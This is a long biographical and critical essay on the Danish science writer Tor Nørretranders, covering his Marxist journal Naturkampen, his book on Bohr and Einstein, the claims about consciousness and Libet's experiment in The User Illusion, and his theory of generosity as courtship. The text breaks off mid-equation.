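# Tor Nørretranders: Danish science writer, lecturer and Edge contributor

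## Who is Tor Nørretranders, and how did he become a science writer?

Tor Nørretranders, born in Copenhagen in 1955, is a Danish science writer and lecturer who has written more than thirty books. Readers outside Scandinavia know him mainly for *The User Illusion* (*Mærk verden* in Danish, 1991), which argues that consciousness handles only a tiny share of what the brain takes in. In Denmark he had an audience well before that, first as a left-wing critic of science and then as a newspaper and television journalist.

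Nørretranders took his degree at Roskilde University in 1982, after seven years as a journalist. In *Bio*, the short biography on his website, he lists it as a cand.techn.soc., roughly a master of science, in the philosophy and sociology of science applied to socio-economic planning. The philosophy and sociology of science deal with how scientists establish what they know, what interests steer their work, and what other people do with the results. He had started in environmental planning, and Waneck (2005) explains in a history thesis at Aalborg University that Roskilde offered training specifically for jobs in Denmark's new environmental administration. After graduating, he worked for a year at the Technical University of Denmark.

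### Naturkampen and "capitalist science"

Waneck's thesis is about *Naturkampen* ("The Struggle over Nature"), the journal Nørretranders edited throughout his studies, subtitled "Socialist journal for natural science, technology and medicine". He and Per Sørup had the idea in 1975. They knew each other from Det Fri Gymnasium, an upper secondary school where Sørup taught and Nørretranders was a pupil. The first issue came out in September 1976, when Nørretranders was 21. He already edited a column on science and society in the daily *Information*, and its contacts helped him assemble an editorial board that included a biologist, a physicist, a physician and the biochemist Jesper Hoffmeyer, who came up with the name. The founders wanted people whose scientific work was respected by colleagues, and they kept out dogmatic theorists because they feared that one of the decade's many small Marxist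 groups would take over the journal.

It printed 3,500 copies and ran for 63 issues before closing in 1991. Waneck considers it one of the central journals in the Danish environmental debate, though his account relies partly on interviews in which Nørretranders, Hoffmeyer and the physicist Oluf Danielsen recalled their own youth.

The journal's contributors made two claims about science, the second going much further than the first. The first was that experts take sides. Sørup's articles on dioxin, a poison found in the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, show how they argued for it. He traced dioxin from Vietnam, where American forces had sprayed the weedkiller, to the Italian town of Seveso, where a chemical plant exploded in July 1976, and to the herbicides and wood preservatives that Danish workers handled. The Danish environmental agency would not take a position, because a study by French and Vietnamese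 researchers contradicted one by Dow Chemical, a large producer of the weedkiller. Sørup thought the agency should have been in no doubt. Danielsen called this kind of work "combat positivism", meaning that it applied the usual methods of measurement on behalf of the workers.

The second claim was that capitalism shapes the content of science as well as its use. A 1979 article on the contraceptive pill connected the two. Eight women who had suffered blood clots had gone to court. Its four authors conceded that nobody could prove the pill was to blame, but they attributed this to the methods of clinical research, which in their view already contained a theory of what may count as evidence. The journal looked to German Marxism for philosophical support. Jürgen Habermas had argued that natural science serves a technical interest in controlling physical processes. Alfred Sohn-Rethel went further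 and traced abstract thought itself to trade, in which buyer and seller ignore a thing's use and consider only its price.

Nørretranders and Hoffmeyer cared most about this theoretical side. Nørretranders made the stronger claim in the title of his first book, *Om kapitalistisk naturvidenskab* ("On Capitalist Natural Science", 1976), and he discussed the role of modern physics in capitalist societies in a lecture that the journal later printed as "Is natural science true to nature?" He set out what he wanted instead in a 1978 essay with two fellow contributors. They looked back to the socialist scientists of 1930s Cambridge, above all the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who believed that science was neutral and that governments should plan it for the common good. The three argued that governments had indeed planned science, but to produce the atomic bomb and the military research of the Cold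 War. They concluded that freeing research from business was not enough. Socialists needed research that actively served their cause, and they had to overcome what Nørretranders called the professional schizophrenia of a scientist who was neutral at work and political in the evening.

For the second issue, he interviewed a drug company representative who had lost his job after telling customers about side effects. In 1979 he wrote that socialists might join the civil service to leak information to environmental groups, taking enough care to escape punishment. Waneck, who is generally sympathetic, notes that such advice came close to asking officials to bypass the democratic system. The advice reflected a fear of "ecofascism", a society in which the state saves the environment by constantly monitoring nature and people.

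The historian of science Helge Kragh criticized relativism in the journal itself, in a 1979 article on the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who had put science on a level with religion and ideology. Kragh answered that, on this view, no one could tell medicine from magic, and large companies would steer research even more than they already did. He still thought that science needed a socialist critique. But his objection applies to *Naturkampen* too, because a writer who says that society forms the content of science has to explain why some of that content is right. The dioxin case supports the claim about partial experts quite well, but it gives much less support to the idea that chemistry itself would have turned out differently under socialism. The biologist Thomas Söderquist led the public criticism, in *Information* and in the journal, and directed it mainly at Hoffmeyer's attack on the prevailing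 theory of evolution.

The sharpest reply to Nørretranders himself came from the left. In its first years the journal had distrusted computers and biotechnology, but a special issue of December 1981 on "clever technologies" presented both as possible answers to ecological and social problems. Nørretranders expected information technology to replace the accidents and anarchy of the market with central control, and he coined the phrase "post-stochastic capitalism" for the society that would follow ("stochastic" means governed by chance). According to Thomsen, in *Det uendeligt store i det uendeligt små*, a polemic against the two friends, Nørretranders also expected the new technologies to eliminate the environmental damage.

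Hans Jørgen Thomsen thought both men were carried away by their machines. Behind the foreign word he saw an old doctrine, held from the late Engels to Stalin, that growing productive forces inevitably break the social order and create a new society. He argued that technical invention does not lead to social renewal in that way, and that Nørretranders was so busy scolding the left for its ignorance that he seemed to forget who controlled the technology. Thomsen added that heavy industry moved to poor countries as rich ones modernized, which the talk of an information society left out. He agreed that the left should try to influence how the technologies developed. His summary is a little unfair, since Hoffmeyer, in a passage Thomsen himself quotes, expects the existing system to fail to deliver the technologies' promised benefits, but his objection to deducing a society from its technology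 still holds.

### Newspapers and television

Besides his work on *Naturkampen*, Nørretranders wrote for *Information* from 1975 to 1982, for the weekly *Weekendavisen* from 1983 to 1985, and then for about a year for the business magazine *Børsens Nyhedsmagasin*. *Information* also published his second book, *Kræftens frie spil* (1980), whose title, "The Free Play of Cancer", is a pun on the Danish phrase for free market forces. Cancer had been one of *Naturkampen*'s main subjects.

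In 1986, the year he gave up the journal, Nørretranders moved to television, where he edited and hosted *Hvælv* ("Vault"), a science magazine program at the Danish Broadcasting Corporation. He says the program ran from 1986 to 1989, but according to other accounts he left the broadcaster in 1988 and was then at Chaos, a company that produced science journalism and television, until 1990. Both could be right if he kept making the program from outside the broadcaster. The Danish Writers' Union gave him its non-fiction prize in 1985, and the Danish Publicist Club gave him its publicist prize in 1988. He also published three books in 1987 and edited a series called *Nysyn* for the publisher Munksgaard from 1987 to 1989.

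### *Det udelelige*: Bohr against Einstein

Nørretranders's most substantial book of these years is *Det udelelige* ("The Indivisible"), which Gyldendal published in 1985, a hundred years after the birth of the physicist Niels Bohr. In the preface, reprinted in the Swedish edition (Nørretranders, 2025), he warns the reader not to expect a biography. The book examines what Bohr's work means for people today, in parts on physics, mysticism and politics. He describes his method as journalism, reporting a discussion that is still going on and letting both sides speak. He interviewed many of the physicists involved, among them John Bell, David Bohm, Alain Aspect and John Wheeler, and he tells the reader that he uses the word "I" where he can no longer rely on the work of wiser people.

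It centers on the quarrel between Bohr and Albert Einstein. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light that took shape in the 1920s, generally gives only probabilities for the outcome of a single measurement. Einstein concluded that the theory was incomplete and that a particle must have definite properties that the theory leaves out. Bohr thought it meaningless to speak of such properties apart from the apparatus used to measure them.

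In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues sharpened the point with a thought experiment. Two particles interact and then fly far apart. By measuring the near one, a physicist can predict with certainty what a corresponding measurement on the far one will show. They reasoned that measuring the near particle could not have disturbed the far one, so the far one must have had the property all along, and a theory without that property is incomplete. Bohr replied that physicists cannot treat the far particle separately from the experiment as a whole.

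This looked like a matter of taste until 1964, when Bell showed that it had measurable consequences. If the particles' results are fixed from the start, and no influence passes instantly between them, the results on the two sides can agree only up to a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts that they will exceed it. In the early 1980s, Aspect and his colleagues in France measured pairs of photons and found that the results did exceed the limit.

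Nørretranders sides with Bohr, though with more reservations than one might expect from a Danish centenary book. He thinks the experiments bore out Bohr's insight of 1935 but that Bohr's arguments for it were weak. In his view, Bohr could not always tell which of his conclusions rested on intuition and which on reasoning, and his disciples were too devoted to point this out. He also holds that no one can understand Bohr without understanding Einstein. Decades later, in an interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 241*), he said that, as a Dane, he was still basically on Bohr's side, and that he loved Einstein too. Rutt objected that both men were probably wrong and that the evidence does not decide between the surviving interpretations. Rutt has a point, because Aspect's result rules out the combination Einstein wanted, definite properties without any influence at a distance,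 but not the theory of Louis de Broglie and Bohm, which keeps definite positions and accepts the influence. The experiments therefore confirmed what quantum mechanics predicts but did not settle whether Bohr's philosophy of it is right.

The opening chapter, which has hardly a formula in it, gives a good idea of how he explains things. It begins with the American physicist Richard Feynman, who asked which single sentence should survive if a catastrophe wiped out all scientific knowledge, and chose the one saying that everything consists of atoms. Nørretranders then goes back to the ancient Greeks, whose word *atomos* means "indivisible", and shows how well the idea worked by 1900. A speck of dust in water jitters because molecules knock against it, and he points out that one can describe this with statistics, with a mental picture, or in principle by calculating the path of every molecule,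 and that all three agree. Then Ernest Rutherford's assistants fire particles at a metal foil and some bounce straight back, so the atom must have a tiny dense core with electrons circling far outside it. (Nørretranders dates the experiment to 1911, which is the year of Rutherford's explanation; the particles bounced in 1909.) But circling electrons give off energy, so they ought to spiral inward and all matter should collapse. The chapter ends in 1912, when a foreign visitor, the young Bohr, arrives with an idea.

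The part on mysticism covers complementarity, Bohr's view that some phenomena need two descriptions that exclude each other, as when an electron appears sometimes as a particle and sometimes as a wave. Bohr hoped to extend the idea beyond physics. Nørretranders also examines the writers who had begun to build a half-Eastern world view on quantum mechanics, and he finds as much of it unconvincing as convincing. The last part covers Bohr's attempts to persuade statesmen to support an "open world" after the atomic bomb. According to The Susijn Agency's *The Indivisible*, a page written to sell translation rights, it owes a good deal to the peace movement of the 1980s, in which Nørretranders took part. The agency also quotes Joachim Israel, a reviewer for the newspaper *Politiken*, who found the book as exciting as a crime novel.

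Gyldendal published a new Danish edition in the spring of 2022, with an afterword that follows Bohr's and Einstein's ideas up to the present. The Susijn Agency says renewed interest in quantum computers prompted the new edition. In a comment of less than a page in the 2025 Swedish edition, Nørretranders says that Bohr has become more important over forty years and mentions a few corrections, mostly to dates and expressions of time. He also reports that Aspect received the Nobel Prize in Physics in December 2022, some months after the Danish edition appeared. The book had relied on Aspect's experiments when they were only a few years old.

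### *Dansk dynamit*: counting Danish science

In 1990 Nørretranders and Tarjei Haaland wrote *Dansk dynamit* ("Danish Dynamite") for Forskningspolitisk Råd, a Danish council on research policy. Its subtitle describes it as an assessment of the international standing of Danish research by bibliometric indicators, which are based on counts of publications and citations. Such indicators compare how often a country's articles are cited, on average, with the average for the world. They measure attention, which is only loosely tied to quality, and the younger Nørretranders might well have dismissed them as positivist.

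Denmark had slipped markedly by this measure during the 1980s, and the two authors warned of an "impending catastrophe" for the country's research system. Others in Denmark had counted citations before them. The thesis *Drøftelsen af forskningsindikatorer i dansk videnspolitik* discusses an earlier bibliometric study and places *Dansk dynamit* in a debate from 1989 to 1991 about the quality of Danish research.

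The predicted catastrophe did not happen. Danish citation impact rose steeply over the next two decades, and people began to speak of a "Danish miracle" after Gunnar Öquist and Mats Benner described the rise in 2012, according to *The scientific impact of Danish research 1980-2020* (Schneider and Norn, 2023). The forecast was wrong, but the diagnosis may have been right, since the fall in the 1980s was real. The warning may even have helped prevent the catastrophe, though the citation figures alone don't show whether it did. The rise has since ended. In 2023, *Citations*, an article in the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, University Post, reported that the miracle was over.

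## What does "Mærk verden" argue, and does it hold up?

Gyldendal published the 572-page *Mærk verden*, roughly "Sense the World", in 1991. In it Nørretranders argues that consciousness is what remains after the brain has discarded nearly everything the senses deliver, and that people mistake this remainder for their whole self. In *Bevidsthed*, a long review for the psychology journal *Psyke & Logos*, Køppe (1991) recalls a television newsreader stumbling over the hard words while presenting the book. Køppe says this was about the 27th time he had heard of it, and calls the media campaign one of the best for years. The newsreader said that the critics all praised the book, but Frederik Stjernfelt's review in *Information* on publication day was mixed. Stjernfelt thought Nørretranders explained natural science as well as ever, but found his theory of consciousness and the self imprecise and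 below the ordinary standards of the humanities.

The Danish edition sold more than 100,000 copies, about one for every fifty Danes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Value of a Vowel*. Viking published Jonathan Sydenham's English translation in 1998 as *The User Illusion: Cutting Consciousness Down to Size*, and The Susijn Agency also lists publishers in Germany, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands, Japan and Romania.

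### Maxwell's demon and the cost of forgetting

The argument begins with a physics puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in the nineteenth century. Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called his demon, that watches the molecules of air in a box and works a door between its two halves. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One half grows hot and the other cold, and the difference in temperature can drive an engine. The demon seems to produce work without expending any, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

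Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, both at IBM, argued that the demon must use energy when it erases its records of the molecules, not when it measures them, as physicists had long supposed. A bit is the unit of information, equal to one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Copying or moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, but erasing it releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 K, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon's memory is finite, so it must erase old records to make room for new ones, and this uses up whatever the sorting gained. Nørretranders told The Jim Rutt Show that an article by Landauer in *Nature* in the late 1980s first drew him into the subject.

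In a chapter of *The User Illusion* excerpted on Barnes & Noble's page for the book, he then takes up a question that the physicist Wojciech Zurek raised in 1988, whether the demon could summarize its records in a short formula and then forget the formula using little energy. If it could, the second law would fail. Nørretranders concludes that nobody can compress a full description of the world so far, and he connects this with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no formal system rich enough for arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. A simpler reason is that there are far fewer short formulas than possible arrangements of molecules, so most arrangements don't have one.

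Køppe considered this combination of thermodynamics, information theory and the theory of computation the book's most important insight and, as far as he knew, a new one. But he advised against applying it to psychology. A stone's temperature sums up countless states of its molecules, and Nørretranders treats consciousness as a similar summary of what the senses take in. Køppe objected that this goes straight from physics to the mind and skips biology, where one would have to explain how such ordered structures develop over time.

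The energy figures support his caution. *Brain activity and cognition*, a paper on thermodynamics and the brain, cites work by Laughlin and colleagues in which blowflies used around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information. The paper notes that this is far above Landauer's limit; the factor is about 17 million. The limit therefore does not explain why the flies use so much energy, and the physics gives Nørretranders a good analogy for consciousness but no mechanism.

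### Eleven million bits and sixteen

By Nørretranders's figures, the senses send the brain about 11 million bits every second, ten million of them from the eyes, and a person is conscious of about 16. The ratio is 687,500 to one, which he rounds up to a million. In a 1998 online chat on the same Barnes & Noble page, he called the 11 million figure a mainstream one from neurophysiology textbooks. The conscious figure comes from studies, many of them from the 1950s, of how much information people can consciously process when they make distinctions. The value of 16 matches a German estimate that a "psychological moment" lasts about a sixteenth of a second, with one bit to each moment. The number varies even within the book, where Køppe found values from 16 to 100 and a table that gives the eye 40 conscious bits per second and the nose one.

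Køppe questioned what these figures measure. One bit per second for smell can only mean that a person in a laboratory can tell whether a smell has changed. He suspected that the figure of 40 bits per second for sight came from tests of when a flickering light seems to become steady. This guess doesn't fit the studies Nørretranders describes, but Køppe's main objection doesn't depend on it. Laboratory tests like these measure how well people tell simple signals apart under artificial conditions. Ordinary perception works with memory, meaning and feeling, which don't come through the sense organs, so conscious experience is not a part of the sensory input that can be compared with the whole.

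Køppe anticipated and rejected the reply that all this additional processing makes consciousness look smaller still. He argued that nobody with a realistic picture of the nervous system would have expected consciousness to mirror all of its work, and that the finding shocks only people who had assumed otherwise. On The Jim Rutt Show, Nørretranders defended his figures by comparing them to the weight of a table, which a furniture designer needs to know even though it isn't the whole of design. This is a fair defence of measuring things, but it doesn't answer Køppe's complaint that the experimenters had measured something else.

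Later research broadly supports the small number. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of measurements and estimated the rate of human behavior at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist manages two words a second, at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar result. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which works out to 11.8 bits per second. Other tasks in their table range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects.

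Estimates of sensory input have grown since Nørretranders wrote the book. Zheng and Meister calculate that the six million cones of a single eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, and they put the ratio of input to behavior at 100 million to one. The retina compresses the signal before it leaves the eye, so the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, still ten times Nørretranders's figure for vision. The size of the gap between input and output depends a good deal on where one measures the input, while estimates of the output differ only by a factor of a few.

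This output may not be the same as consciousness. Meister explained to The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which comes to about 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that hitting the same key harder doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The figure measures how fast a person settles the outcome of a task, and a typist may see, hear and feel a great deal in the meantime. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador nevertheless told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought. His colleague Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), but he thought that unconscious processes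 such as walking could run at much higher rates. Nørretranders draws a similar distinction between conscious and unconscious processing, which means that the 10 bits don't cover everything a body does.

Zheng and Meister have an answer for people who feel they see far more than 10 bits' worth. Vision is sharp and colorful only near the center of gaze, but people have the impression of detail everywhere because they find it wherever they look. This may be the best evidence for Nørretranders's claim that consciousness misleads people about itself. But it doesn't show that people have no experience of the blurred remainder. Someone who closes his eyes at a dinner party and can't describe the table may have seen it but not remembered it.

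The two biologists give Nørretranders less support on the unconscious. They discuss kittens that experimenters raised among vertical stripes, so that the animals saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. Even if the kittens' brains absorbed this change perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. A signal can enter the eye without the brain keeping or using it, so the brain may lose most of the millions of bits that Nørretranders treats as valuable information that a person possesses without being conscious of it. The kitten example is narrow, though, because it concerns the general statistics of scenes and not, say, the recognition of faces.

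### Exformation and the user illusion

Nørretranders needed to explain how people who exchange so few bits can understand each other so well. His example is a story about Victor Hugo, which he found as a teenager in the *Guinness Book of Records*. Hugo had gone on holiday after finishing *Les Misérables* and wanted to know how it was selling, so he sent his publisher a letter that said only "?". The publisher replied "!". The story may be a legend, but it still illustrates the point.

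Claude Shannon's information theory measures how hard a message is to predict, regardless of its meaning. If the publisher could choose only between "!" and a full stop, and both were equally likely, his answer carried one bit. But Hugo's question mark stood for all his worries, which the publisher understood because he knew the situation, and the publisher's reply stood for sales figures and reviews. Nørretranders calls what they left out exformation, meaning information that a speaker deliberately discards but the listener can call up again. In the Barnes & Noble chat he gave the "yes" of a wedding as another example, and said exformation is closely related to "depth" in complexity theory, which concerns the work that went into producing a message. A writer who reads 500 books to write one produces a lot of exformation.

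The idea is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with the bandwidth figures. Køppe noticed that Nørretranders finds Shannon's concept of information bizarre because it leaves out meaning, yet uses it to measure consciousness. Hugo's relief on reading "!" was presumably conscious, and one bit doesn't measure it. If a single bit can call up so much in a reader's mind, 16 bits per second may accompany a rich experience.

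Alan Kay, who worked on graphical interfaces at Xerox, used the term "user illusion" for the picture a computer screen gives its user. He called it a "simplified myth", as quoted in Salon's *Consciousness dethroned* (1998). The folders on a screen don't exist inside the machine, which contains only zeros and ones, but they let people get their work done. Nørretranders argues that the mind similarly gives people a picture of the world and of themselves that helps them survive, and that this picture need not resemble what lies behind it. He conceded on The Jim Rutt Show that the bare text lists of the early IBM machines were also an illusion, though a less helpful one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same comparison in *Consciousness Explained*, also published in 1991.

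Nørretranders says that consciousness is an illusion like the one a computer presents to its user, but the brain has no user outside it. An illusion normally has to appear to someone, and if that someone is already conscious, the comparison explains little. He can say that the user is the whole person, and that the illusion guides the person much as an instrument panel guides a pilot. But this still doesn't explain why looking at the panel feels like anything.

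### Libet's experiment

Nørretranders argues that consciousness is late as well as narrow, relying on the work of the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In the 1960s Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that begins before a voluntary movement. Libet wanted to know when, during this change, people decide to move. In an experiment he and three colleagues published in the journal *Brain* in 1983, volunteers flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, which is visible only when averaged over many movements (about forty here), and another electrode recorded the muscle's activity. After each movement the volunteers reported where the spot had been when they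 first felt the urge to move.

When movements weren't planned in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and the urge to move came about 200 milliseconds before. Nørretranders used rounder numbers on The Jim Rutt Show, placing the decision exactly halfway through a full second.

| | Libet's unplanned movements | Nørretranders's retelling |
|---|---|---|
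| Brain activity begins | 550 ms before movement | 1,000 ms before |
| Person is aware of deciding | 200 ms before | 500 ms before |
| Delay of awareness | 350 ms | 500 ms |

The order of events is right. (Libet found about a full second when volunteers had planned ahead, though the urge still came late.) But the retelling more than doubles the time between the conscious urge and the movement. Nørretranders was speaking from memory, more than thirty years after writing the book, and even Køppe credited the book with a thorough analysis of the experiments.

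Køppe had two objections to Libet's conclusion. The first was that people in Kornhuber's version moved a finger about 1,000 times, and anyone who does that will soon do it automatically. Libet's shorter series weaken this point. The second objection, which has lasted better, was that Libet's volunteers had already made their conscious decision when they agreed to move now and then. Køppe compared this to a person who decides to make coffee, then leaves the steps to the body and thinks about something else. Someone who measured that person's brain five seconds later would find no link between thought and action. For all anyone knew, Køppe wrote, the volunteers' standing instruction to move might regularly set off readiness potentials by itself.

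Twenty-one years later, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene modelled something like this mathematically in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012). In their model, brain activity x drifts up and down at random, changing in each small time step Δt by (I − kx)Δt plus noise, where I is the weak push from the instruction to move at some point and k is a leak that pulls activity back down. When x happens to cross a threshold, the person moves. Researchers line up dozens of recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Because every recording ends in a crossing, the average climbs smoothly towards the threshold, even though the brain had not decided anything when the climb began.

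Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people at unpredictable moments and asking them to respond at once. If the model was right, the fastest responses would come when activity happened to be near the threshold already, so a slow drift would precede them, beginning well before the interruption. They found that drift. On this account, as *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains, the decision falls about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to the moment when people report deciding, so most of Libet's gap disappears.

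The model has not settled the matter. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a signal but let them skip the wait when they chose, then compared these skips with instructed ones. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a self-chosen skip approached, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that the noise falls before people act. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, also revised the model to use noise that is correlated over time, as it is in real brains. In 2025 *Probing for intentions* still described the meaning of the readiness potential as contested. The result Nørretranders built on in 1991 is therefore no longer firm, though nobody has shown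 that conscious decisions come first.

The philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne questioned the timing itself. They deny that the brain has a central place where things become conscious at one exact moment. If they are right, there is no exact moment of awareness against which to time a decision to a fraction of a second. Nørretranders describes consciousness as a construction of the brain, so he should have some sympathy with this view, but his claim of a half-second delay depends on such a moment.

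### The I and the Me

Nørretranders distinguishes the I, the conscious self, from the Me, the whole person including everything unconscious. This lets him avoid the conclusion many people drew from Libet's experiments, that free will is an illusion. On his account, the Me starts the movement even though the I doesn't, so the person still has free will.

Libet instead thought that consciousness could use the remaining fraction of a second to veto a movement already under way. Jim Rutt gave the example of a piece of cake that the Me wants and the I can at most refuse. Nørretranders answered that the question of freedom should be entirely about the Me. He says Libet was very fond of the distinction between the I and the Me, but Libet wanted consciousness to have real power. *Half a second to stop being wicked* (Blackmore, 2004) reports that Libet's last book described consciousness as a field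 with powerful effects. Nørretranders's view doesn't require consciousness to have such power. He compares the I to a chief executive who believes he runs the company while the staff get on with the work.

His best examples involve skill. As a boy he played goalkeeper, and would find himself in mid-air before he knew that anyone had shot. The footballer Michael Laudrup watched a video of play with him and said that it just happened, although Laudrup's game clearly depended on reading the space around him. People who hear their own voice half a second late begin to stutter, while stutterers in the same situation often stop stuttering, which Nørretranders attributes to the delay disrupting their self-monitoring. These examples make a good case that intelligent action can go on without conscious supervision, but they are weaker evidence about slow decisions such as changing jobs. Salon also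 pointed out that Nørretranders belittles consciousness in a hefty book that displays supreme control over his knowledge.

Moving free will to the Me also leaves open the main question of which of the Me's actions are free. Cravings and tics belong to the whole person too, and nobody calls a tic free. Nørretranders doesn't answer this question in the interview. He responds to the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who denies free will, by arguing that even if everything has a cause, nobody could calculate a decision in advance, because only the universe is a big enough computer to work out its own future. But the weather is also hard to calculate, and that doesn't make it free. And if Schurger's model is right, chance helps determine when a volunteer's finger moves, and chance isn't an act of either the Me or the I.

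Køppe complained that the two terms had little to do with any psychological theory of personality, apart from some likeness to the work of the American George Herbert Mead. He compared this to making up a private definition of energy and expecting physicists to take it seriously. Nørretranders can fairly answer that he needed a distinction for a philosophical problem and was free to name its parts. Køppe's criticism in a footnote is harder to answer. Psychoanalysts distinguish the repressed from the preconscious, which is everything a person can bring to mind at will, and Nørretranders leaves the preconscious out. People rarely think about their own telephone number but can recall it in a second. Counting only the bits in awareness at a given moment therefore makes the I look smaller than it is.

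The book also draws on the American psychologist Julian Jaynes, who thought the "I" was a recent development. In his theory, people before roughly the time of Homer heard their decisions as the voices of gods and had no inner space in which to deliberate. Rutt found this hard to believe and suggested that such people were conscious but lacked a concept of themselves. Nørretranders agreed that by consciousness he meant awareness of being aware. This narrow definition makes his small numbers easier to accept but less startling, because they exclude most of what people ordinarily call experience.

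### The English-language reviews and the last chapters

Reviewers abroad were mostly friendly. Kirkus Reviews (1998) highly recommended the book but called its contents speculations, and the publisher still quotes *The New York Times* on "a sophistication rarely seen in popular science writing". American Scientist's *Nanoviews* (1998) said that the idea was not new and that the book was less than the sum of its parts, although the parts were good. Salon's reviewer enjoyed the science but tired of the paradoxes, and thought Nørretranders had given up the pretense of objectivity to pursue an agenda. Køppe had made a similar complaint in 1991. He wrote that *Det udelelige* followed a scientific dispute through its history, whereas *Mærk verden* picked out the experiments that supported its thesis and called them revolutionary without saying for whom. He considered this method risky, because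 the author has to know the objections in advance, but not unscientific.

The agenda is clearest in the last four chapters, which Køppe thinks read like pieces written for other occasions. Nørretranders argues there that civilization makes the world straight and flat, so people in the so-called information society suffer from too little information. Fully describing a meadow would take far more bits than describing a car park. But describing the static on an untuned television would take even more, and nobody longs for static. Nørretranders recognizes this problem and says that what people want lies in a "continent of complexity" between order and randomness. He is probably right about the meadow, but counting bits can't identify what belongs in that middle range.

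## What did he argue for in his later books and in Danish public life?

After *Mærk verden*, Nørretranders turned from the mind to how people treat one another and the planet. He argued that people are more generous than economists suppose, and later that nature is generous too. He made this case in about twenty books and in lectures and exhibitions.

Nørretranders held short posts at the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts in 1990–91 and at Risø National Laboratory, a research center founded for nuclear energy, in 1993. Copenhagen Business School made him adjunct professor of the philosophy of science in 2003. By his own account, he has lectured to academics, companies and trade unions, and advised the Council of Europe and various Danish government bodies. He also wrote the welcome text on the website of Jacob Jensen Design, the studio of the designer who gave Bang & Olufsen's hi-fi its look.

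The most ambitious of these jobs was the Mindship Foundation, which he directed in 1995–96. Copenhagen was the European Capital of Culture in 1996, and Mindship brought about 70 artists and researchers to the old naval base at Holmen for three seminars over three months. Nørretranders interviewed most of them for television. The media artist Vibeke Sorensen and the composer Karlheinz Essl took part in the second seminar, on order, complexity and beauty. In *The Genesis of MindShipMind*, written for one of Mindship's own publications, Sorensen and Essl (1996) called Mindship perhaps the best example anywhere of art and science working together. Their account of the first week is less flattering. Nørretranders had asked everyone to say yes before saying no, but Sorensen watched the scientists arrange their subjects in a "pecking order", with philosophy at the top and biology at the bottom,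 while the artists felt shut out. She and Essl asked every participant for a statement, and almost everyone gave one. They had a computer recombine the phrases at random so that no discipline would rank above the others.

Participants in the seminar also quarreled about beauty. The biologist Karl Grammer showed blended pictures of women's faces and explained that people find symmetry attractive because it indicates health. Sorensen objected that modern artists often prefer asymmetry, and wondered how much the preference for certain faces came from genes or from advertising. The artists finally decided that the biologists were talking about attractiveness rather than beauty.

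### *Det generøse menneske*: generosity as courtship

Six years later Nørretranders wrote a book on the biologists' side of that quarrel. *Det generøse menneske* (2002), published in English in 2005 as *The Generous Man*, starts from Darwin's theory of sexual selection. Sexual selection favors traits that help an animal mate, even if they shorten its life, and Darwin used it to explain the peacock's tail. Nørretranders thinks it also explains why people give things away, make art and send doctors to foreign wars. Publishers Weekly quoted his line that "everything spiritual, beautiful, and wise is 'merely' an aid to getting laid."

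The theory came from the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi, who asked in 1975 why a peahen should believe a peacock's display. His answer, the handicap principle, was that the tail is such a burden that only a fit bird can carry it. Generosity can work the same way. Suppose that giving away half a day's catch attracts a partner, which adds 4 units of reproductive success. A skilled hunter soon catches more, so he loses only 1 unit by giving, for a net gain of 3. An unskilled hunter would go hungry and lose 6, for a net loss of 2, so only skilled men give, and anyone watching can trust the gift as a sign of skill.

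Many biologists no longer accept Zahavi's explanation of why this works. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that he was wrong to think that waste makes a signal honest. Most of the field had accepted the principle after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990, but Penn and Számadó show that Grafen's model has a different logic, which requires only that signaling be harder for the weak than for the strong. In the hunters' case, if the skilled man loses nothing by giving, perhaps because he has more meat than he can eat, he still gives and the unskilled man still doesn't. The signal stays honest because the unskilled man would have to give up 6 units to send it, which he never does.

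Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for a wide class of signals. Let z be the amount a signaler gets, B(z) its benefit to him, and ẑ the amount that the receiver would want to give someone of his quality. The trade-off T that comes with signaling must then have the form

T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

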